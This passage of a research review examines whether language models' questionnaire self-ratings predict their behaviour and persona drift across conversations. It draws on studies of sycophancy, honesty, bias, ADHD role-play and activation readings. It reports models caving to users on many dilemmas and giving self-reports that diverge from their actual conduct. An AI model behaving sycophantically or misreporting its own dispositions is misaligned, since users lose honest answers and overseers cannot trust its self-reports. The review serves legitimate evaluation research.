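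Eleven models rated statements of this kind from 1 to 7, such as that the model intended to avoid losses consistently over the next 20 rounds of the card game. For each task they rated two strategies, which were opposites in every task except honesty. In the card game, the two were avoiding losses and seeking gains. The models then did the task, either in the same conversation or in a new one. The prompts did not tell them to act as they had said they would. The table gives the average correlation within each model, using the question type with the strongest link to behaviour.

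| Task | Intention or attitude, same conversation | Intention or attitude, separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, same conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.03 |

Across the first three tasks, self-ratings and behaviour in the same conversation had an average correlation of 0.40, which Kocielnik and colleagues describe as human-level. This average includes ratings of intention and answers to the question type that the theory made most relevant to each task. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour. When self-ratings and behaviour came from separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty and implicit bias, though it was negative for implicit bias. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and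 Llama 3.3 70B, kept a positive correlation when the researchers combined all four tasks.

However, the correlations rest on less evidence than the number of data points suggests. Each model contributed 54 points, 27 for each strategy, and each point pairs a rating with how closely the behaviour matched the rated strategy. Suppose a model rates its intention to use its own judgement at 6.5, with a behavioural match of 0.95, and its intention to defer to the user at 4, with a match of 0.40. If the 27 runs for each strategy give nearly the same result, the points form two tight clusters and the correlation is close to 1. That correlation reflects only a single comparison of whether the model acted more in line with the strategy it rated higher.

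The published plots show two clusters of this kind for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. In the card game, higher intentions also went with closer matches among runs that had rated the same strategy. Counting models is therefore safer than counting runs. The correlation was positive in 10 of 11 models for honesty, 8 of 10 for sycophancy and 8 of 11 for risk-taking. These counts are convincing for honesty but only suggestive for sycophancy and risk-taking. The comparison with people is also loose, because the human figure of 0.47 describes differences between people, not between two strategies rated by one respondent.

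Another analysis in the same study is more useful for research on drift. For each pair of matched runs, Kocielnik and colleagues calculated how much the intention ratings and the behaviour each differed between the two strategies. In the card game, larger differences in intention went with larger differences in the number of cards (a correlation of 0.46). For sycophancy there was no relationship (−0.02), even though the ratings and behaviour came from the same conversation.

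### A questionnaire that changes the behaviour

When a model completes the questionnaire and the behavioural task in one conversation, the questions and its answers are still in context during the task. It may then act consistently with those answers, as it might continue any text consistently, even if it had no such disposition before. Comparing average behaviour after different questionnaires shows how strongly this material can influence the model.

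| Before the task, the model answered | Cards turned over (out of 32) | Answers changed to match the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8.9 | 55% |
| The Big Five Inventory | 13.2 | 17% |
| Questions about avoiding losses, or about independent judgement | 8.1 | 0% |
| Questions about seeking gains, or about deferring when uncertain | 18.9 | 43% |

Questions about seeking gains doubled the number of cards, although they only asked what the model thought of the strategy. Questions about independent judgement eliminated sycophancy. In a separate conversation, the same models gave in to the user on more than half of the dilemmas, so their self-ratings no longer predicted their behaviour.

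The table doesn't show whether the models were following their own answers or the questions. Both stay in the context, and a question that names a strategy may work as a hint. A researcher could separate the two by changing the model's ratings before the task begins. If the behaviour changed to match the new ratings, the model would be following the answers, but if it stayed the same, the questions would be the more likely cause.

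The Big Five Inventory row is the most worrying for drift studies. The questionnaire mentions neither cards nor users' opinions, but completing it cut sycophancy from 55% to 17%. A researcher who left such a questionnaire in the transcript at turn 20 could change the model's behaviour for the rest of the conversation and then report the change as drift. This is another reason to ask the questions in a copy of the transcript.

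### The negative correlation for implicit bias

The correlation of −0.59 seems to mean that models become more biased when they intend to be fair. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to how people sometimes show a prejudice more strongly when they try to suppress it.

The scoring method could explain the negative correlation more simply. Suppose a model rates its intention to categorise words without bias at 6 and its intention to categorise them quickly and intuitively at 4, then sorts the words in the same stereotyped way in both cases. This behaviour might score 0.1 as a match for the unbiased strategy and 0.9 as a match for the quick, intuitive one. The higher intention rating is paired with the lower match score, so the correlation is close to −1 even though the intention had no effect on the sorting.

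The other results fit this explanation. The word associations were strongly stereotyped in most models and hardly changed with the strategy, while the ratings changed a lot. A direct comparison of bias scores from matched runs showed only a weak relationship (0.16). So the negative correlation mostly reflects models that endorse fairness but still make stereotyped associations. As expected, it persists in separate conversations, since neither the endorsement nor the associations depend much on what came earlier in the conversation.

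The remaining link for honesty also calls for caution. The two honesty strategies were to report well-calibrated confidence and to keep confidence stable. These aren't opposites and have no common scale, so part of the difference between them may come from how the researchers scored each one. In separate conversations, three models had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven others were at 0.15 or below. Honesty ratings may therefore be useful for some models, although hardly any had a correlation near the average of 0.53.

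### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the value-action gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) examines whether models act in line with the values they state. Chetvergov and colleagues cite it as a forerunner of STONIC, their comparison of ratings, choices and free text in the same situations.

Models rated responses one at a time and also chose between pairs of them. In the typical configuration, the model chose the response it rated higher about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half a match. If ratings and choices were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. It was lower for long social situations (62%) than for everyday dilemmas, moral choices and conflicts about AI (72–74%). All 17 configurations with enough data were above 50% in all four sets of situations. Ten of them, all instruction-tuned, also passed stricter statistical checks.

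This is a better result for ratings than any in the personality studies. The model rated and chose in separate requests, so it can't have been reading its earlier answers. But it rated particular responses, not itself, and choosing from a list is only partly behaviour, since the model doesn't have to carry out the response it picks.

The results again differ by answer format when the same data are converted into value profiles. Conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence and security in the free-text answers.

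### Why self-ratings and behaviour disagree

Poor instruments explain part of the gap. Contreras replaced human traits with habits that models clearly have and found much the same gap, so the use of human traits isn't the main problem. But that study kept the Likert format, which may also distort the results. The 25 models' rankings on the 60 multiple-choice items were unrelated to their rankings on rated statements about the same topics (an average correlation of −0.07). If two kinds of self-report disagree this much, at least one would fail to predict behaviour however consistently the models behaved.

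The Big Five may also have done badly because there were no real differences in personality to measure. When Kocielnik and colleagues replaced the neutral prompts with 30 personas, such as a TV set designer and a retired businessman, the correlation between openness scores from two sessions rose from 0.01 to 0.61. Openness then had a correlation of 0.21 with risk-taking in the same conversation, about what research on humans would suggest. One of two statistical tests found this increase significant, and the other self-reported Big Five traits still predicted almost nothing. The personas also did not restore the link between intentions and behaviour in separate conversations, though a character's job is a poor guide to how readily they give in to a user.

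The evidence better supports the idea that the questionnaires and tasks concern different situations. Self-ratings predict behaviour better when the questions describe it more closely. STONIC's ratings of particular responses predicted choices between those responses quite well, while its PVQ-40 profiles were almost unrelated to free text. Song and colleagues found a similar gap between questionnaires and replies to real queries. A close match isn't enough, though, since the sycophancy questions described the coming task exactly but predicted nothing when the model answered them in another conversation.

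That failure points to the third explanation, that a model may have no stable trait to report. This looks right for sycophancy. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave in to the user after rating independent judgement, but gave in on 75–100% of the dilemmas when no questionnaire came first, so no single self-rating could be accurate in both conditions. Chetvergov and colleagues found a hint of something similar when they trained linear detectors to predict a model's answers from its internal activations. On new sets of situations, detectors for ratings worked well, while detectors for choices did worse than a baseline with shuffled labels.

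But an unstable trait can't explain why the models' self-ratings of guardedness were wrong. People's ratings of guardedness were fairly reliable (0.62) and agreed with the judges', so the models did differ consistently in how cautious they were.

Drift research looks for behaviour that changes with context, so such changes aren't a flaw in the measurement, but the ratings need to change with the behaviour. The sycophancy results can't show whether they do, because the questionnaire came before the task in both arrangements, when nothing had yet happened that could have changed the ratings. Ratings from the two arrangements could therefore have a correlation of 0.59, compared with −0.02 for behaviour, even if the task would have changed them. Testing this would have required asking the questions again after the dilemmas.

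## Studies that repeat the ratings during a conversation

To find out whether ratings change when behaviour does, researchers have to measure both at several points in the same conversation, but few studies have done this. The earliest studies took ratings before and after a short task, or compared conversations of different lengths.

### Early designs

Frisch and Giulianelli (2024), in *LLM Agents in Interaction*, gave GPT-3.5 agents one of two personas. The "creative" persona was high on all Big Five traits and the "analytical" persona was low on all of them. Each agent completed the Big Five Inventory before and after writing a personal story of about 800 words. Some agents wrote alone, while others first read a story by an agent with the opposite persona.

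The creative persona's ratings stayed about the same in both conditions, even though its language changed. When the agents wrote alone, a simple classifier could tell the two personas apart 98.5% of the time from how often they used certain kinds of words, such as pronouns or words for positive emotions. After the agents had read each other's stories, the classifier's accuracy fell to 66.15% (guessing would give about 50%). The creative agents adapted their language more than the analytical ones did.

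The analytical persona's ratings rose on all five traits after it wrote alone, and rose less after it read a partner's story. The partner's influence therefore can't explain the rise. The ratings may have moved towards the midpoint, or acquiescence (the tendency to agree with items whatever they say) may have grown. Greater acquiescence would raise all five scores because each trait in the BFI-44 has more forward-keyed items than reverse-keyed ones.

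Kovač and colleagues did find a change with conversation length. They had models play characters in simulated conversations about topics such as chess and poetry, then gave the characters the PVQ. For the long conversations they used Mixtral 8x7B playing the Tolkien characters, because it had been the most stable of their 21 models in short ones. Its rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.16 after 43. Its ipsative stability hardly changed, so each character still ranked its values in much the same order whichever topic it had discussed. Kovač and colleagues suggested that the characters were all moving towards a similar value profile, and a further analysis confirmed this.

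Here the ratings themselves drifted, but it is unclear how much this would affect behaviour. Even in the best model, a character's benevolence score correlated at less than 0.3 with the number of coins it gave to the beggar, and that figure comes from short conversations.

In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model discussed 36 personal topics from a psychology experiment on how people become close. The researchers gave the model 14 questionnaires, with 40 scales in total, after topics 12, 24 and 36. Llama 3.1 8B, which had no assigned persona, showed no significant change on 23 of the 40 scales, compared with 7 for Llama 3.1 405B and 5 for GPT-4o.

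Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more. They noticed that larger models invented personal memories and feelings, which then stayed in the conversation, while smaller ones often answered as an AI. This is plausible, but the number of significant changes also depends on how much a model's ratings vary from run to run. If a larger model's ratings vary less, as they did in PERSIST, a smaller change is enough to reach significance. The study also took no ratings before topic 12 and had no conversations about impersonal topics for comparison.

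### Earlier answers as conversational history

Most personality tests of language models present each item in a fresh chat. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *CAPE* that people use models in ongoing conversations, so they placed the earlier questionnaire items and the model's answers before each new item. *CAPE* therefore shows how earlier items affect answers to later ones, and it leaves open-ended conversation for future work.

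One study gave seven models a 120-item Big Five inventory, with and without conversation history, and repeated it with changes in wording, option order and temperature. History usually made the ratings more consistent. When the options appeared in three different orders, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same score all three times on 45% of the items without history and 91% with it. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved only from 37% to 41%. History also changed the models' personality profiles, most of all in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

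Sandhan and colleagues then tested whether the models were answering the items or continuing a pattern. The models originally chose option C, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", for only two or three of the 120 items. When the researchers replaced every earlier answer in the history with C, the two GPT models chose it for 30 to 35 items. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for every item, which puts all five of their trait scores at the midpoint.

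If a model's real answers stayed in the transcript, the model could copy them in the same way. However, visible answers made the smaller models in PERSIST less consistent.

Sandhan and colleagues argue that scores with history are also more accurate, because these scores were closer to people's ratings of 32 fictional characters. The improvement was small. With GPT-3.5 Turbo playing the characters, the average error fell from 6.94 to 6.45, compared with 8.21 for random answers.

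### Steady self-ratings and fading behaviour

*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of ratings and behaviour over several turns. Five models played students with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. A persona prompt described strong, moderate or weak symptoms, and each prompt had three versions. A default persona was told only "You are a student". In a second scenario, the personas were employees instead of students. The analysis covers 3,952 conversations of nine turns each.

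Half of the conversations were unscripted. The persona talked about its day with a friend, played by Gemini 3.1 Pro, who asked open questions. In the scripted half, the persona instead received nine fixed messages. Three of them, sent in random order, each contained a description of a situation or a question about one, such as listening to a teacher for 20 to 30 minutes. Two requests to explain further followed each of the three.

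After turns 3, 6 and 9, the model completed an ADHD questionnaire as its persona, in a copy of the conversation that was then discarded. Three judge models rated the latest three turns with the observer version of the same questionnaire. They were not told which persona prompt the model had received. Scores on both versions run from 0 to 36, with higher scores meaning more symptoms. The table shows the change between turns 3 and 9 in the school conversations.

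| Persona | Conversation | Self-rating | Observer rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong symptoms | Unscripted | +0.1 | −4.0 |
| Strong symptoms | Scripted | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Moderate symptoms | Unscripted | −0.3 | −2.8 |
| Moderate symptoms | Scripted | +1.2 | −0.1 |

In unscripted conversations, the strong personas described themselves the same way throughout, while the judges saw fewer and fewer symptoms. A researcher using only the questionnaire would have reported no drift. Fixed messages removed 97% of the decline in the judges' ratings. The judges' ratings of the weak personas barely changed, but those ratings were already near zero and could hardly fall.

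Across the three assigned personas, observer ratings in unscripted school conversations fell by about 2.3 points. Observer ratings of the employees fell by about 1.6 points, while their self-ratings also stayed steady. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues analysed scripted and unscripted conversations separately and didn't test the difference between them, but it is far too large to be noise. The school ratings fell by 1.13 points per three-turn interval without a script and 0.02 with one, each with a standard error of 0.05.

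The judges are a weaker part of the study. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro served as both judges and personas, so they rated some of their own conversations. Their agreement on unscripted school conversations was moderate, with a reliability of 0.72 and a wide confidence interval (0.25 to 0.87). Five psychologists agreed closely with the judges, but that comparison used 20 one-off accounts of a working day. Nobody checked whether people would also notice the decline between turns 3 and 9.

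### Why the self-ratings may have stayed the same

The persona prompt was still in the context at turn 9, and it described many of the symptoms that such a questionnaire covers. A model could therefore answer by referring back to the prompt, regardless of how it had been talking. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues think the models did more than this, because some items, such as one about avoiding new challenges for lack of confidence, share no wording with the prompts. But at least one version of the prompt mentions ADHD by name, so a model could infer the answers to those items from what it knows about the disorder.

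The scores also suggest that the models were translating the prompt into ratings. One version of the prompt set the strong persona's inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity at 6 on a seven-point scale. That is five-sixths of the way up the scale, equivalent to a score of 30 out of 36. In a separate experiment with single responses, the strong student personas rated themselves 30.2 on average. This average includes the other two versions of the prompt, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

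The default student's self-rating is even harder to interpret. In the same single-response experiment, the student rated itself 18.2, about the same as the moderate persona, while the judges gave it only 4.4. A model that chose the midpoint on every item would score 18, so this rating may come from choosing midpoints. Such a score could stay steady for a whole conversation without measuring anything about the student.

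The decline in observer ratings also has more than one possible explanation. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that later turns may have offered fewer chances to show the persona. A conversation about school might start with lessons and homework and move on to lunch, where forgotten assignments are less likely to come up. The judges can score only what appears in the three turns they read, while the questionnaire covers the symptoms every time. The persona could therefore be just as strong at turn 9 but less visible.

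The scripted conversations fit this explanation, because every three-turn segment covered one situation in which symptoms could appear. But messages about concentrating, working in groups and finishing homework might also have strengthened a persona that was weakening. To separate the two explanations, researchers could copy an unscripted conversation at turns 3 and 9 and ask about the same long lecture in each copy. Similar scores would suggest that the persona had only had fewer chances to appear, while a lower score at turn 9 would suggest that it had weakened.

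In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues used a similar method with longer conversations. Seven models played eight characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, including the beginning, and added the same test questions each time so that the characters had the same chance to appear in the answers at every point.

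The models answered interview versions of the Big Five Inventory in free text, and a judge model scored the answers. As the dialogues got longer, the profiles still moved away from the characters' reference profiles and towards those of the same models without a persona. Answers to questions about a character's background or expertise got worse, as did the style, knowledge and consistency of the dialogue. The researchers also counted the word patterns that distinguished persona answers from answers given without a persona, and found 41% fewer at the end than at the beginning. Larger models lost less of their persona, but even the largest lost some.

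The interview profiles and the dialogue ratings changed more when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they asked about the character. Differences in token count didn't explain this. A persona may therefore weaken unless the model regularly uses it, which would also fit the results of the scripted ADHD conversations.

*Persistent Personas?* shows that personas don't always fade just because they have fewer chances to show, although it can't settle whether that was the cause in the nine-turn ADHD conversations. It also shows that asking a character about itself doesn't always bring the persona back. The ADHD ratings may have been easier to keep up because the prompt described the symptoms being measured. Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't collect Likert ratings, so it's unclear whether those would have faded along with the interview answers.

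If models can still find their persona in the prompt, repeating it should help only a little, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found roughly this. With three reminders containing the full persona, the average persona score still fell from 26.3 to 13.2. Compared with no intervention, full reminders and requests to reflect on the persona slowed the later part of the decline by 22–38%, while instructions to show specific behaviours slowed it by 87%. But like the scripted messages, these instructions may directly produce text that scores highly.

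### Ratings compared with activation readings

Observer ratings depend on what a model happens to write. Activation readings partly avoid this problem because researchers calculate them from the numbers inside the model as it processes text. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared such readings with ratings in eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, each on its own topic.

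After every reply, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy to rate how happy it was "right now" from 0 to 9, and then discarded the copy. They asked similar questions about its interest, focus and impulsivity. These are momentary feelings, which can change in people while their traits and values stay the same. The models were also fairly small (1 billion to 27 billion parameters), so the results may not apply to the largest current models.

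Martorell and Bianchi built the happiness reading by having each model answer neutral questions under instructions to sound happy or sad. They used the average difference between the two sets of activations, adjusted for how much the activations varied, to define a direction inside the model. The reading measures how far the activations lie in that direction. They built the other three readings the same way.

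Average ratings of all four feelings rose by 0.30 to 0.86 points between turns 1 and 10. The readings for happiness, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations, while those for impulsivity rose. A researcher who relied only on the ratings would have concluded that the models were becoming happier and more interested.

A response bias could explain part of this result. None of the questions had a reversed version, so a growing preference for high digits would raise all four ratings. Socially desirable responding is a less likely explanation, because it should have lowered the impulsivity rating. The four ratings tended to be high or low at the same turn (average correlation 0.23), while the readings were slightly negatively correlated (−0.10). Martorell and Bianchi also had the models rate how long and how formal their last reply was. If those ratings rose over the ten turns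 as well, the change in the four ratings would probably have little to do with feelings.

### How the rating question affects the answer

Martorell and Bianchi also compared readings taken before and after the rating question. The earlier reading is an average over the model's previous reply, and the later one is taken just before the model gives its rating. Among the combinations of model and feeling with a clear positive link, the earlier reading explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings and the later one explained 13.6%. The ratings therefore followed the model's state after the question more closely than its state during the previous reply.

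Asking about a feeling typically shifted the reading by 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary user message at the same point. Asking about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much, so the mention of a feeling didn't cause the shift.

A constant shift would cancel out in a drift study, but this one apparently varied. Readings at the start of consecutive ordinary replies typically correlated at 0.50, while the reading after the rating question correlated at only 0.12 with the reading at the start of the next ordinary reply. So the question removed most of what distinguished one point in a conversation from another. Asking it in a discarded copy of the conversation keeps it from affecting later replies, but it can still affect its own answer.

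The ratings still contained some information about the model's state. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards one end of a feeling and then the other, without changing the conversation, the average rating changed by 0.9 to 2.1 points. But the ratings weren't specific to the feeling being rated. A rating was linked more closely to the reading for its own feeling than to any of the other three readings in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and feeling. The models' ratings of themselves also resembled their ratings of the user.

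The readings may measure only the emotional tone of the text. The "after" reading may also partly reflect the digit that the model is about to write, because it comes from the same computation as the rating. In two checks, however, the readings behaved as expected. Pushing the activations in a given direction usually changed the model's writing to match, and instructions to express a feeling raised the corresponding reading. Martorell and Bianchi argue that even if the readings measure only tone, a rating that doesn't follow the tone of the previous reply is a poor measure of the model's state.

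### Open questions in long coding sessions

The conversations in these experiments are short compared with working sessions with a coding agent, which may run for hours. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 such sessions from volunteers, each with 28 to 2,484 user messages. At various points, the researchers asked 25 open questions, including "What's your favorite programming language?", in copies of the sessions that they then discarded. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the default assistant).

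The baseline was the same set of questions asked after meaningless filler text of the same length. The drift gap is the difference between the scores after the conversation and after the filler. In one example, the model said after the filler that it had no preferences, but chose Python after the real coding session. In the main comparison, 23 models continued from the same session, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.3 points. Most of these models were reading a transcript that another model had written, so the result doesn't show how far each would drift in its own session.

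In all the sessions, the model's answers to direct questions about its identity stayed close to the maximum score, while its tone and stated preferences changed. A questionnaire with questions only about whether the model was an AI assistant would have missed these changes. The steady identity scores resemble the steady ADHD self-ratings, although here both the steady answers and the changing ones were free text.

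The shift was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions, and it shrank slightly afterwards. A study that compared turn 40 with turn 5 could miss a shift that happened before turn 5, so the baseline needs to include a measurement from before the conversation. The ADHD study's multi-turn experiment lacked this measurement because it started measuring at turn 3.

The size of the shift also depended on the judge. The main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points across the 57 sessions for Claude Sonnet 5. Five judges disagreed about whether the average gap was positive or negative, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. They agreed more on which models drifted more. Ding and colleagues therefore relied more on measures that need no judge, such as how often an answer contained phrases like "as an AI" or "I prefer". Newer models still varied widely in a September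 2026 extension, where Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 points and GPT-6 had almost none.

By contrast, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used activations to track how far three models moved from their default assistant role, and found drift mostly in conversations about philosophy and therapy, while coding conversations stayed stable. The two results may be compatible, because a model can keep the role of a coding assistant and still become more willing to name a favourite language. Ding and colleagues also tried steering activations along one direction, but this did not reproduce the judged change.

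Researchers can also compare free-text answers without a judge. *SPASM* (2026) asks a persona about its concerns, emotions and motivation at set turns, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance from the first answer. This avoids rating scales, but the distance doesn't show in which direction the persona has changed. Two answers with the same meaning but different wording also have a distance above zero, so researchers need to know how far apart repeated answers are when nothing has changed.

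### Interpreting ratings and behaviour together

These studies found several combinations of steady and changing measures, each with more than one possible explanation. In the table, "behaviour" includes replies to users and decisions in tasks.

| Ratings | Behaviour | What may have happened to the persona | How the method could produce the pattern | A useful check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
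| Steady | Steady | It didn't change, or it changed before the first measurement. | The items are saturated, the model copies earlier answers, or the task doesn't involve the trait. | Measure before the conversation, and make a small deliberate change to the persona to see whether the measures detect it. |
| Steady | Changes | The model can still describe it but expresses it less. | The model reads its ratings off the persona prompt, later turns offer fewer chances to show the trait, or the judge reacts to length or style. | Present the same situation at both turns in discarded copies. |
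| Change | Steady | The model's description of itself changed, but its conduct didn't. | Response bias grew, the answer format changed, or the task is too insensitive. | Use reverse-keyed items and both directions of the scale. |
| Change | Changes in the same direction | It drifted. | A questionnaire left in the transcript influenced the behaviour, or the model and the judge share an idea of a good answer. | Discard the questionnaire, and have people rate some replies. |
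| Change | Changes in the opposite direction | Self-description and conduct came apart. | A growing response bias hides the real change, a scale has the wrong direction, or the question alters the state it asks about. | Check the scoring, and add control questions about something unrelated. |

The strong ADHD personas and the creative persona in the writing experiment belong in the second row. The results for happiness, interest and focus resemble the last row, except that they compare ratings with activation readings instead of behaviour. The fourth row looks like the clearest evidence of drift, but agreement between self-ratings and behaviour can be misleading when the questionnaire and the task share a conversation. For instance, self-ratings of sycophancy predicted behaviour only when they did.

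Researchers need precise measurements to show that a rating is steady. In the unscripted school conversations, self-ratings changed by an estimated average of 0.06 points between turns 3 and 9, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to +0.2. That rules out an average change close to the decline in observer ratings. Self-ratings could still have changed within individual conversations, because a three-point rise in one would cancel out a three-point fall in another. Researchers should therefore report both the average change and how much it varied between conversations.
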